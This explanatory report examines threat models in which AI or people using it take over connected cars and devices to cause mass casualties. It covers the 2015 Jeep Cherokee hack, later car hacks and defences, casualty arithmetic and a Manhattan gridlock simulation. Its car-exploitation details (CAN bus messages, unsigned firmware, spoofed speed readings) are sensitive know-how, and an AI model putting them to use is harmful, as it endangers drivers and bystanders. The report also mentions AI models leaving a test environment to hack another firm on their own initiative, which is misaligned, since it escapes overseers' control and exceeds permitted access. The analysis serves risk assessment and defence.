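# Mass-casualty scenarios in which AI controls connected vehicles, trains, aircraft and everyday devices

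## The threat model and the steps from software to injury

Cars, trains, aircraft, insulin pumps and kitchen appliances contain computers that control how they move, heat or deliver drugs. Engineers call such machines cyber-physical systems. Many connect to a network, and thousands or millions may run the same program.

Those facts are the starting point for a family of threat models in which an AI system, or a person using one, takes control of many connected machines at once and injures or kills people through them. A threat model is an explicit account of who could cause a harm, by what route, against what, and what would have to be true for it to succeed. The models in this family rest on two claims with very different support. The first, that someone can interfere with a single machine from a distance, is well established, and US researchers did it to a moving Jeep in 2015. The second,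 that such interference could hurt large numbers of people in a single event, is a far bigger claim, and most of the argument is about it.

### Where the scenario came from

In November 2017 Justin Cappos, a systems and security researcher at New York University, warned that hostile states could use Britain's roads as a weapon. In *Hackers could take control of cars and kill millions, ministers warned*, Ellson (2017) reported his view that hackers could remotely control any car built since 2005, and that deaths were inevitable within five years unless carmakers fixed the flaws. In *Hackers now able to take control of cars to cause deliberate accidents*, Mortimer (2017) quoted him as saying that any nation able to launch a cyber-strike "could kill millions of civilians by hacking cars". Cappos wanted governments to make software updates for cars mandatory.

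His warning is hard to check. Its five-year deadline passed in November 2022, but it applied only if carmakers did not fix the flaws. Cappos also said that hackers might already be causing accidents unnoticed because nobody was looking for the evidence, so a lack of recorded deaths would neither refute nor support him. The scale of the claim is easier to test. Mortimer put the number of internet-connected cars in Britain at about nine million. Killing even one million people there through those cars would require an average of one death for every nine cars, including parked ones.

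Mortimer's account of the warning does not involve AI. Three months later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed how criminals, terrorists and states might misuse the technology. Its 26 authors came from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere. The paper described two ways in which one attack could cause "simultaneous failures on an otherwise implausible scale". Many robots might be controlled by one AI system on a central server, or each robot might run its own copy of the same system and receive the same misleading input. A doctored road sign that fools one human driver may not fool the next, but cars running identical software will tend to misread it in the same way.

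The survey's worst case was an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, a very different target from a family car. The survey covered only deliberate misuse of technology that existed or looked plausible within five years. It warned that some of its scenarios might not be technically possible by then, or might never happen even if they were. It describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to use it.

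Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, took the warning seriously but doubted that it was new. In the World Economic Forum's *3 ways AI could threaten our world*, he pointed out that turning every traffic signal in a city green at once would also be disastrous, and that a fairly centralised electricity grid already exposes people to large blackouts. He recommended stronger security, backup capacity and decentralised decision-making. Stone is right that the weakness lies in shared control, which is much older than self-driving cars. AI might put more machines under shared control and make it easier to gain access to them.

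In The Jerusalem Post's *Crisis worse than 9/11 could come out of AI arms race*, from February 2019, Amit Meltzer, a cybersecurity consultant and former chief technology officer of a government agency, imagined an AI algorithm that made four million Toyotas crash at the same moment around the world. He said that this "would be worse than 9/11" and that AI could make such attacks infinitely easier than existing hacking methods. The interview gives no mechanism for the attack and no basis for the figure of four million. Christian's *Former Israeli Tech Chief* retells the scenario as terrorists hacking millions of cars, although Meltzer had named no culprit.

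### Three roles for AI

These warnings use "AI" for quite different things, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to another.

AI can be an attacker's tool, doing some of the technical work for a person who wants the harm and picks the target. Brundage and colleagues expected such tools to increase the number of people able to attack, the pace of their attacks and the range of targets worth attacking. They also noted that AI could control more machines at once than any human team could, for example by steering every drone in a swarm. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which seven teams' AI systems found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. This is evidence about how hard it is to break into a system, but much weaker evidence about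 how a vehicle's brakes would behave after a break-in.

AI can also be the controller inside the device, as in a self-driving car, and attackers may target that AI. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an image of a stop sign with a few pixels changed, which a person still reads correctly but an image classifier mistakes for something else. A controller can also make the same mistake across a whole fleet without any attacker.

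Finally, AI can pursue its own ends, or at least use means that no person approved. The usual candidate is an AI agent, a system that works on a task over many steps by using software tools. According to the Small Wars Journal (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had left a test environment, reached the internet and hacked another AI firm on their own initiative. Ynet's *Everyone is talking about AI ‘escaping’* cautions that the worry in such incidents is how quickly models are getting better at hacking, whether or not they have acquired a desire to hack. An agent could break into a system as a step towards completing a routine assignment. However, breaking into a firm's computers does not in itself give an agent control of a train's brakes.

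The roles differ mostly in who initiates the harm and how easily they can do so. A motor responds to a command the same way whether a person, a hijacked controller or an AI agent sent it.

### How a command becomes a movement

In a central heating system, a sensor measures the room's temperature. An embedded controller, a small computer built into the equipment, compares that reading with the setting on the dial. An actuator, the part that turns a software command into motion, force, heat or a dose, then opens or closes a valve. If the sensor reading is falsely low, the room overheats even though the controller and the valve are working correctly. So interference can start at the sensor as well as the controller.

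A car has many such loops. Mortimer says a car typically has 50 to 100 embedded controllers, which handle everything from door locks to power steering and brakes. Fortune (2016) explained that the controllers share an internal network, but only a few communicate with the outside world over cellular, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or satellite navigation signals. Much of the risk therefore depends on how well the design separates those few from the controllers that run the brakes. If they are well separated, an attacker who breaks into the music player can control only the music player.

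Makers can also send new software to devices remotely, often to a whole fleet at once, through over-the-air updates. In NYU's *With More Tech Comes More Hacking Risk for Smart Cars*, Cappos calls regular updates one of the more promising ways to stay ahead of hackers, since a maker can repair a flaw as soon as somebody finds it. But a stolen credential or an honest mistake could send harmful software to every car through the same channel. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in computer security generally, where central systems make defence easier but make a successful attack more damaging.

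In safety engineering, a fail-safe design puts a machine into its least dangerous state when a fault occurs or a signal disappears. On many lawnmowers, for example, the blade stops when the user lets go of the handle. The least dangerous state depends on where the machine is, however. Stopping works for a lawnmower, but it is less safe for a car in the fast lane, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

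A common-mode failure is one in which a shared flaw makes many machines, or several protections in one machine, fail together. Overlooking it can make a system seem safer than it is. Suppose each of two brakes fails once in a thousand uses, for unrelated reasons. Both will fail together about once in a million uses. If the failures instead come from a shared controller, both brakes will fail together once in a thousand uses, and the second brake will add no protection.

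### The five-step chain

Whatever role AI plays, five conditions must hold before a software event becomes a mass injury. An internet-connected light bulb, one of the least dangerous of these devices, can illustrate them.

1. Reach. The attacker, or the faulty AI system, can get a command to the device. A neighbour whose phone can pair with the bulb has reach. Nobody outside the room has reach to a lamp that works only from its own switch.
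2. Control authority. This is how far software can move an actuator before a person, a mechanical limit or another system prevents it. An app can switch the bulb off or make it flash, but no command will make it shine brighter than its parts allow.
3. Failure of fallbacks. If the bulb goes dark there is usually another lamp, a torch in a drawer or plain daylight. Harm requires these to fail as well, or to come too late.
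4. Replication across devices. The same thing has to happen in many devices within a short time. One bad update from the maker could darken every bulb of a given model in an evening. An attacker who has to deal with each home separately gives the early victims time to complain and the maker time to respond.
5. A dangerous physical setting. A bulb that goes out above a sofa is a nuisance. Above a steep staircase, with somebody halfway down, it could mean a broken leg.

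Most of the evidence covers only part of the chain. A demonstration on a single car can establish reach and control authority without establishing replication. An accident involving an ordinary software defect and no attacker may prove that software had enough control authority to kill and that the fallbacks failed. Both kinds of evidence are useful, but headlines that present either as proof of the whole chain are misleading.

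### An invented example

Rough arithmetic shows how much the missing steps matter. Every number below is invented and describes no real fleet.

| Factor | Invented value | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cars running the same software | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 cars |
| Share that the attacker reaches | 40% | 400,000 cars |
| Share of those in a dangerous setting (moving fast at that moment) | 5% | 20,000 cars |
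| Share of those whose fallback fails | 10% | 2,000 cars |
| Serious injuries per failure | 0.5 | 1,000 people |

Control authority has no separate row because the example assumes the software has it. If the software could not make the car do anything dangerous, the result would be zero regardless of the other numbers.

If the fallback failed in 0.1% of the endangered cars instead of 10%, perhaps because the brake pedal kept a mechanical connection that software could not override, the toll would drop from 1,000 people to 10. The attacker would still reach 400,000 cars, and 20,000 of them would still be moving fast, but only 20 would lose their fallback. A hundredfold cut in any other factor would have the same effect, so the number of vulnerable devices, which the warnings tend to lead with, is little help in estimating the toll on its own. For four million Toyotas to crash at once, as Meltzer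 imagined, every one would have to be within the attacker's reach and moving, with a driver who could do nothing about it, but most cars are parked at any given moment.

The arithmetic can also mislead in the other direction. Multiplying the percentages works only if each one describes the cars remaining from the row above, but analysts will often have only an average for the whole fleet. Suppose that the 10% is such an average, so that 100,000 of the million cars have a weak fallback. Anywhere from none to all of the 20,000 endangered cars might be among those 100,000. The toll could then be anywhere from zero to 10,000 people without changing any average in the table.

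There are reasons to expect some dependence. The flaw that lets an attacker in may also disable the fallback, a common-mode failure inside each car. An attacker who can choose the moment will not choose it at random, so the share of cars on the road may exceed the daily average. Other dependencies lower the toll. The most connected cars may be the newest, with the best automatic braking, and heavy traffic puts more cars on the road but slows them. Without data on a particular fleet, nobody can say which effect is larger, so any confident claim that the toll would be high or low deserves suspicion.

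### What counts as a catastrophe in law

"Mass casualty" ordinarily means deaths or serious injuries to many people in one event. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, set a numerical threshold that other states have since adopted. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the statute, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

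The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold. Illinois followed in 2026 with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The number 50 is arbitrary. A California State Assembly analysis records that an earlier draft of the California bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, and the British government's National Risk Register grades impact on a scale rather than setting a single threshold. By the American standard, the first version of the invented example is a catastrophe, but the version with the better fallback is not. The toll exceeds the threshold once the fallback fails in more than one in 200 endangered cars.

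Besides meeting the casualty threshold, an incident under the California and New York laws must involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. An AI agent that took over vehicles by itself would fit this wording well. The controller inside a self-driving car probably would not, since it is unlikely to be a general-purpose model of the required size. A model used as an attacker's tool is harder to classify, because the answer depends largely on how closely the person supervised it. On a plain reading, if someone planned and directed every stage of an attack on cars with a frontier model's help and injured 200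 people, the incident might still fall outside the definition.

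## The 2015 Jeep Cherokee takeover and what it showed about cars

In July 2015 Wired reported that two security researchers had interfered with a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while it was travelling along a motorway near St. Louis. The researchers were Charlie Miller of Twitter and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive, and the driver was Andy Greenberg, a Wired reporter who had volunteered (Fortune, 2015). Three days after the report, Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, recalled 1.4 million vehicles. No AI took part, but the case is relevant because the researchers published a detailed account of how far they got into an ordinary car and what stopped them from getting further.

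### Why the radio shares a network with the brakes

Many cars turn the music up as they go faster, so the radio needs a speed reading, as do the dashboard, transmission and anti-lock brakes. Separate wires for each connection would add weight and cost, so carmakers attach these systems' controllers to a shared line, usually a Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. Each message a controller sends reaches all the others on the line.

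A basic CAN message carries a label for its content, such as wheel speed, but no proof of who sent it. Engineers designed the system in the 1980s, when only the car's own parts could connect to the network and there was little reason to verify the sender. If one of those parts also has a cellular connection, an attacker who takes over that part can send messages that the other controllers cannot distinguish from genuine ones.

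The Jeep had two of these lines. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) lists the engine, transmission, brakes and power steering on one, and comfort features such as heated seats and air conditioning on the other. The touchscreen radio, part of a system called Uconnect, had a cellular connection and was connected to both lines, so the layout did not isolate the steering from the radio.

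The computer that handled the radio's internet connection could not put messages on either line directly and had to go through a second chip. The researchers spent several weeks studying that chip's software, then replaced it with their own version. The chip accepted the replacement because it did not check for a digital signature proving that the software came from the maker.

How much an intruder could do from there depended on the car's driver-assistance features. Parking assistance turns the steering wheel and adaptive cruise control applies the brakes, so the steering and brake controllers have to accept commands from the network. Valasek and Miller believed these features make driving safer, but pointed out that they also give an attacker a way to control the car.

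### What the researchers did to the Jeep

Carmakers had tended to dismiss earlier work because it required physical access to the car. In 2010 a team from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego stopped a car's engine and interfered with its brakes by sending messages on its internal network. Critics replied that anyone who could get that close could cut a cable. The team broke in remotely the following year, but did not name the car or explain the attack in detail. When Miller and Valasek later took over functions of a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius from inside the vehicles, Toyota said it focused on preventing wireless attacks from outside. Miller told Scientific American, in *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls*, that remote access was "the big difference" in the Jeep work.

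Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek chose the Jeep after comparing the designs of a large number of vehicles. It had many wireless connections, a simple internal network and plenty of computer-controlled features, and they could afford one. Because they picked it for looking easy to hack, it is a poor guide to the average car of 2015.

The researchers at first expected to have to stay close to the Jeep. Then they found that Sprint, the mobile carrier that connected it to the internet, did not block traffic between devices on its network, so one of them, Valasek, could connect from Pittsburgh to the Jeep in St. Louis. An attacker still needed access to Sprint's network. The US government's alert, CISA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015), also lists this condition.

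According to Hackett (2015) in *Wired Jeep hack*, the researchers turned up the radio and the air conditioning while the Jeep was on the motorway, then cut the transmission. Pressing the accelerator made the engine race, but the Jeep lost half its speed and then slowed to a crawl. PBS News Hour described this as killing the engine. Hackett's version is more likely, because a stopped engine does not race, and the method for stopping the engine in Valasek and Miller's paper worked only at low speed.

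The most dangerous effects worked only at low speed. They relied on diagnostic commands, which mechanics use to test parts and which most controllers ignore once a car is moving faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour. Below that speed the researchers could disable the brakes or turn the steering wheel, though according to The Truth About Cars' *Security Flaw in Uconnect Lets Hackers Remotely Kill Jeep's Engine* (2015) the steering worked only in reverse. Scientific American reported that they shut down the brakes after cutting the transmission and that the Jeep ended up in a ditch beside the road. On the researchers' own account, the car must have been moving slowly, not at motorway speed, when the brakes failed. They warned that an attacker might get around the low-speed limit by falsifying the car's speed reading.

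The Jeep also resisted some commands better than the Prius had. In the Prius, false instructions to brake could override genuine messages to the contrary. When the Jeep's brake controller received contradictory messages, it switched off collision prevention, so the driver lost a safety feature but the car did not brake without warning.

### How many vehicles were exposed

Valasek and Miller estimated the number of vulnerable vehicles with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Biologists net some fish, mark them, put them back and net again. The fewer marked fish in the second catch, the larger the estimated population. During one session, Valasek and Miller found 2,695 vehicles that appeared vulnerable, and only 21 of them turned up twice. Their formula gives 2,694 × 2,694 ÷ 19, or about 382,000 vehicles, with a standard deviation of about 89,000, so they published a range of 292,000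 to 471,000.

The range understates the uncertainty. It extends only one standard deviation either way, so even if the method fitted perfectly, the true number would fall outside it about a third of the time. The researchers acknowledged that the fit was not perfect. The method works best when every vehicle is equally likely to be found. If some Jeeps were online far more often than others, they would account for many of the duplicates, and the estimate would be too low.

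After the recall of 1.4 million vehicles, Valasek and Miller wrote that their own estimate of the number of vulnerable vehicles seemed "a bit low". But the two numbers measure different things, because the recall covered every vehicle with either of two radio models, whether or not it was using the cellular network. The researchers also did not break into the vehicles they counted, so they could not be certain that every one was vulnerable.

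### The recall

The researchers reported the exposed connection to Fiat Chrysler in October 2014. The company learned in May 2015 that the connection was open over the cellular network, and it released a software fix on 16 July, five days before Wired's article.

Sprint then closed the route on its own network. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, dates this to 22 July in *Software security vulnerability* (2015), while Valasek and Miller give 24 July. The change ended the long-range attack for every affected car without anyone needing physical access to the cars. The remaining attacks required the attacker to be near the vehicle.

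The software fix spread more slowly, because Fiat Chrysler mailed it to owners on USB drives. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) shows 537,305 vehicles repaired as of the October 2015 report, or 38% of the total. By July 2016 the figure was 1,134,759, or 80%, which left about 282,000 vehicles without the fix a year after the recall. Those vehicles would still have been open to attack from across the country if Sprint had been unable to block the flaw.

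NHTSA had no record of crashes, injuries or complaints connected with the flaw when it opened its review. Fiat Chrysler also said it knew of no injuries or accidents, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles due to hacking vulnerability*.

### The 2016 follow-up

A year later Miller and Valasek overcame much of the speed restriction on their attacks, but they worked from inside the car. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2016, they showed the same Jeep turning sharply at speed on a country road, according to NDTV's *jeep hackers back at black hat with new and scarier method*. They could also make it accelerate or brake hard. Threatpost reported that they did this with physical access through the diagnostic port, a socket mechanics use.

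In a statement included in Techaeris' *If car hacking is in our future, it could be very bad* (2016), Fiat Chrysler said that the demonstration needed prolonged access to the vehicle and a computer plugged into it, and that the researchers did not appear to have found any new way to gain remote access. The researchers' summary of their talk, in InfoconDB's *Advanced CAN Injection Techniques for Vehicle Networks* (2016), acknowledged that safety-critical systems often resist false messages.

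Neither demonstration showed remote steering at speed, but the gap between them may have been narrower than the company implied. The 2015 route already delivered messages to the line that carried steering and brake commands, so a Jeep without the fix might also have responded to the 2016 commands if they were sent remotely. This is an inference from the design, and testing it on a public road would have been reckless.

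### The Jeep and the five steps

The experiment established reach more firmly than the other four steps from software to mass injury. The researchers used an unmodified car, needed no action from the driver and could carry out the attack from another state.

The takeover demonstrated only partial control of the car. At motorway speed, the researchers could cut power to the wheels and distract the driver, which is dangerous but leaves a person able to steer and brake. They could disable the brakes only at low speed. Later work suggests that the Jeep's motors were capable of far worse and that software checks were holding them back. Such checks are a weaker barrier than a mechanical limit because an attacker may find a way around them.

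The fallbacks mostly worked. Greenberg kept his steering and brakes on the motorway, and he survived going into a ditch. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, judged that the vehicles' safety systems reduce the danger of such an attack but do not eliminate it. Greenberg was also a volunteer who knew that something would happen, and an unsuspecting driver might have reacted worse.

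Miller and Valasek took over one car at a time and did not demonstrate an attack that spread between cars. They thought a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one vehicle to the next, was possible because an infected car could search for others. They did not write one, and they begged readers not to. Even with a worm, an attacker would have had to spread it widely before Sprint noticed and shut the connection. The vulnerable vehicles also ranged from sports cars to heavy pickups, and commands that work on one model may not work on another. The pair had earlier spent a year working out the right commands for the Ford and the Toyota, work that AI agents might shorten.

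The test endangered other drivers on the motorway, who had not agreed to take part. One slow car in fast traffic can cause a collision, but a test on a single Jeep cannot show how the harm would grow if thousands of cars slowed at once, because that depends on how traffic responds.

### Later research on other cars

The next prominent case in which researchers reached a car's driving functions involved Tesla. In *Car Hacking Research* (2016), Keen Security Lab, a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, announced that it had remotely controlled an unmodified Model S, both parked and moving. Fortune (2016) reported that the team applied the brake while the car was moving. Tesla said, in a statement quoted by Sophos, that the flaw worked only when the car was nearby and someone was using its web browser. The team's paper, *Free Fall* (2017), describes entry through either Wi-Fi or the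 cellular network, which suggests a longer range than Tesla's statement does.

Nearly nine years later, a different team, from the security company PCAutomotive, took control of the steering of a 2020 Nissan Leaf. They presented the attack at Black Hat Asia, according to SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025). EVMagz reported that they moved the steering wheel while the car was moving. TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* reports that the attack needed some action by the user. It also lists braking among the functions they controlled, but the evidence for steering is better.

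The Kia and Subaru findings were much broader and gave much less control. In June 2024 the security researcher Sam Curry and his colleagues found flaws that let them send commands to a Kia within about 30 seconds, using only its number plate. Curry's *Hacking Kia* lists what they could do by model, and the list does not include steering or braking. They could locate the car, lock or unlock it, start or stop it remotely, operate the horn and lights and, on some versions, view its cameras.

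Curry and Shubham Shah then found a flaw in Subaru's connected-car service in November 2024 and published it the following January. *Hacking Subaru* describes access to every customer account and connected vehicle in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could again locate, lock, unlock, start and stop cars, and they could see a year of a car's movements, accurate to within five metres. Curry reports no control over steering or brakes. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report. Both companies have now fixed their flaws, and Curry says nobody exploited either maliciously.

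The difference arises because Curry's group sent commands through the services that carmakers and dealers already use, rather than breaking into the cars themselves. They could therefore send only the commands those services offered, and no carmaker offers customers remote steering by phone. But these services are offering more commands over time. In Curry's table, many Kias from 2018 respond to none of the commands, while almost every model from 2022 onwards can be unlocked and started.

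A 2026 finding fits the same pattern at shorter range. UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti theft systems installed by dealers* describes security devices that all relied on a single secret key, so cracking one gave researchers access to the rest. An attacker has to be nearby to connect over Bluetooth, and can prevent a car from starting only if it is not already running. The device stays active even when the buyer has declined to pay for it. UC San Diego's *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* says the researchers reported the flaw in January 2025 and the fix for all affected vehicles came out eighteen months later, on 20 July 2026.

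One audit suggests that an attacker might gain both access to many cars and control over how they drive. In 2025 the security company Kaspersky remotely examined a carmaker's public online services and a contractor's systems. IT-Online reported that attackers with the access Kaspersky found could force a gear change or switch off the engine while the car was being driven. If that holds for a whole fleet, it is closer to the mass-casualty scenario than anything the Jeep experiment demonstrated. But the report describes what the access would make possible, which is weaker evidence than a test on a moving car.

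### Defences and the cars they miss

A carmaker can separate the radio from the brakes with a gateway, a controller that passes on approved kinds of message and blocks the rest. The Tencent team took control of the Model S's gateway and sent their own messages through it. A gateway is a computer, so it protects the brakes only as long as an intruder cannot change its software.

Signed software is therefore a natural companion to separation. The maker signs each piece of software with a secret key, and the car refuses to install anything whose signature does not match. This check would have blocked the replacement software that Miller and Valasek loaded onto the Jeep's second chip. Tesla introduced signing in September 2016, along with an over-the-air fix that it sent out ten days after receiving the report. Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) announced that the same team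 had bypassed the signing and again controlled several of the car's systems at once. Each defence made the attackers' work harder but did not stop them permanently. Signing also does not protect against harmful software that the maker has signed itself.

Two sets of rules now push carmakers towards such measures. UN Regulation 155, which came into force in January 2021, requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity risks from a vehicle's development through its years on the road. They must then show, for each type of vehicle, that they have assessed the risks, put protections in place and tested them. An annex lists threats, including attacks on the maker's servers as well as on the car, and matching measures, such as checks that messages are authentic. Makers must also watch for attacks on vehicles already in use and report to the approval authority at least once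 a year.

ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard published in August 2021, sets out how to do much of this work. Engineers who follow it identify what an attacker might want to reach, rate the possible harm and the ease of attack, and repeat the exercise as the design changes, until the vehicle goes out of service. The standard is voluntary and does not prescribe particular technology, but makers can use it to help show that they comply with the UN rule.

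UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 both leave out many cars. The European Union has applied Regulation 155 to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, so a design approved before July 2022 could stay on sale for two more years without meeting it. Until July 2024, the regulation also had an easier route for designs too old to have gone through the full process. ISO/SAE 21434 covers only systems whose development or modification began after its publication. The United States does not apply the UN regulation. It lets makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

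Neither document obliges makers to rebuild cars they have already sold, and cars often stay in use for well over a decade. The 2014 Jeep, the Model S of 2016 and the 2020 Leaf all predate the rules. PCAutomotive's lead researcher said in May 2025 that his company had received no indication that Nissan had fixed the Leaf's flaws, according to New Mobility News' *Hackers gain remote control of 2020 Nissan Leaf, including steering* (2025).

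## What happens when many cars stop at once

One broken-down car delays the drivers behind it, but they can usually get round it. If thousands of cars stop in the same minute, there may be no way round. The evidence comes from simulations and from robotaxi fleets that stopped by accident.

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) simulates an attack that disables many connected cars at once, and calculates how many disabled cars it would take to break Manhattan's streets into disconnected pieces. The researchers are physicists, most of them at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and they did not address how an attacker would get into the cars. According to the university's announcement, *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), they also make no claim about how likely such an attack is.

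### How stopped cars close a road

The study starts with a simulated three-lane road. Each car follows the Intelligent Driver Model, which calculates its acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car in front and how fast that gap is closing. A second rule lets a car change lanes when doing so would bring it and its neighbours closer to their target speeds. After 100 seconds of simulated driving, the program picks cars at random and freezes them in place. The other cars then pass them where they can.

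The researchers simulated traffic ranging from a nearly empty road to bumper-to-bumper, and disabled anywhere from none to all of the cars. Traffic kept moving in about 15% of the runs, at a much reduced rate, and stopped completely in 85%. These percentages depend on how many extreme cases the researchers chose to include, so they are not the odds of gridlock after a real attack. The more useful finding is the clear gap between runs where traffic kept moving and runs where it stopped.

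An ordinary breakdown slows traffic gradually as a queue forms. In the simulation, a road closed immediately if the stopped cars happened to line up across every lane with too little room to pass between them, even when the remaining traffic was light. Physicists study such events using percolation theory, which describes when randomly scattered pieces connect across a whole system and when random breaks split a network into disconnected parts.

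The chance of a line-up follows from simple geometry. The study allows 7 metres of road per car, including a little room to manoeuvre. To weave between two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes, a driver needs their centres to be at least 14 metres apart. If two cars stop at random points along a road of length L, the chance that they are closer together than a distance s is

q = (s/L) × (2 − s/L)

For a one-kilometre road and a distance of 14 metres, q is 0.014 × 1.986, or about 2.8%. Six stopped cars in each of two lanes make 36 pairs, and any one pair can close the road. The chance that all 36 pairs leave a gap is 0.972^36, or about 36%. The road therefore has about a 64% chance of being impassable, even though the stopped cars are less than 5% of the number it would hold in bumper-to-bumper traffic.

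For a road with k lanes and n stopped cars in each, the study's formula is

P = 1 − (1 − q^(k−1))^(n^k)

A third lane makes a blockage much less likely when few cars stop. With six stopped cars per lane on the same kilometre, the chance of a blockage falls from 64% on two lanes to about 15% on three. With 13 per lane, the chance is 99% on two lanes and 82% on three, so the extra lane no longer gives much protection.

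The formula treats combinations of cars as independent, even though the same car belongs to many of them. It still matched the simulations closely. It also matched the results when the researchers "disabled" a random selection of vehicles, using real positions recorded in a US Department of Transportation dataset.

### The threshold in Manhattan

The researchers next applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. They used each street's length and number of lanes to calculate its chance of being blocked. They then closed streets at random with those probabilities and checked which intersections drivers could still travel between.

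With fewer than about 10 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, small areas are cut off but most of Manhattan stays connected. At about 13, the largest connected area has shrunk to a size comparable to the second largest, which the researchers treat as the point where the city fragments. Above about 20, almost every road is blocked.

Thirteen stalled cars per kilometre of lane is about 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets bumper to bumper, or about 30% of the cars on the road in intermediate traffic. According to Georgia Tech, stalling 20% of all cars at rush hour would freeze traffic completely, and stalling 10% would hold up emergency vehicles. If only 40% of cars had an internet connection, an attacker would have to disable half of the connected cars to reach 20%.

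Vivek and colleagues also estimated the effect of an attack that disabled one manufacturer's cars. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each account for around 10% of vehicles registered in New York State. Disabling one make's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of causing city-wide disruption, and disabling two makes' cars would raise that to more than 95%. These estimates assume that the attack disables every car of the make, including those too old to have a connection.

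Smaller attacks could still cause serious local disruption. In the model, disabling 2,500 cars left more than 95% of Manhattan's street links open, but in one run it blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

Georgia Tech describes the results as conservative because the model leaves out several things that would make matters worse. Drivers avoiding a blocked road would fill the roads around it, people leaving their cars would get in the way of others, and an attacker might choose where to stop the cars instead of leaving it to chance. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, also expects cities without a large grid, such as Boston and Atlanta, to have fewer alternative routes. However, the model also leaves out everything that would clear the streets, such as people pushing cars to the kerb, calling tow trucks or restarting their engines. It is hard to be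 sure that the threshold is conservative without knowing how quickly those things would happen.

### The deaths it does not count

The study gives no death toll. In its simulation, a disabled car instantly becomes a stationary obstacle, and the crashes this would cause are not counted. Yunker told Smart Cities Dive that the cars might have stopped because the attack shut them down or because they had an accident. The cause doesn't affect the measurement of gridlock, but it matters greatly to the people inside. On a fast road, the first injuries would probably come from these collisions, before any queue had formed.

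The blocked streets could cause more deaths later. The researchers measured how many intersections still had a route to a hospital or fire station. Nearly all did when there were fewer than about 10 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, but access dropped sharply once the street network split into disconnected parts. Above about 30 cars per kilometre, only the intersections with a hospital on the spot, roughly 0.5% of the total, still had access to one.

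A patient whose heart has stopped, or who is bleeding heavily, may die because an ambulance arrives a few minutes late. A count of crash victims could easily miss such deaths. As an invented example, if a blockage delays help for 200 people with life-threatening emergencies and one in 20 of them dies because of the delay, there are 10 extra deaths. If the blockage lasts three times as long and emergencies keep arriving at the same rate, there are 30. The length of the blockage therefore matters as much as its extent, and a model that leaves out towing and repairs cannot estimate that length.

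### Dividing cars among separate networks

Vivek and colleagues propose splitting connected cars among many separate networks. With 20 networks, each carrying 5% of a city's connected cars, an attacker who broke into one would have less than a 10% chance of fragmenting the city. To do more, an attacker would have to break into several at the same time. Skanda Vivek, the lead author, also suggested preventing attackers from hacking neighbouring cars together, since a road closes only when stopped cars line up across it.

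The paper claims that splitting cars across 20 networks, combined with conventional security, could reduce the chance of city-wide gridlock to "effectively" zero. That claim is too strong, because cars on all 20 networks may share a software flaw, and a manufacturer's update server could reach cars on every network. An attacker would need longer, but AI agents might be good at repeating the same break-in 20 times.

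### An estimate of 3,000 deaths

Consumer Watchdog's 2019 report *Kill Switch* concluded that an attack on one fleet at rush hour could kill about 3,000 people, roughly the toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Californian campaign group worked with anonymous car-industry engineers. In the report's scenario, the attacker infects cars over weeks or months, then disables their brakes and airbags at a chosen moment.

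| Step | Assumption | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cars one large maker sells in the US in a year | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 cars |
| Share that the attacker infects | 80% | 2,400,000 cars |
| Share of those on the road at the busiest time | 7% | 168,000 cars |
| Share of those that crash | 80% | 134,400 cars |
| Deaths per crash | 1 in 200 | 672 people |

This works out at one death for about every 4,500 vulnerable cars. Consumer Watchdog gets from 672 deaths to 3,000 by assuming that malicious intent would raise the rate to one death per 1,000 vulnerable cars. It mentions disabled airbags, cars steered to cause maximum damage and overwhelmed emergency services, but it admits that their effect is hard to predict and doesn't calculate the new rate. That assumption accounts for more than three-quarters of the 3,000 deaths.

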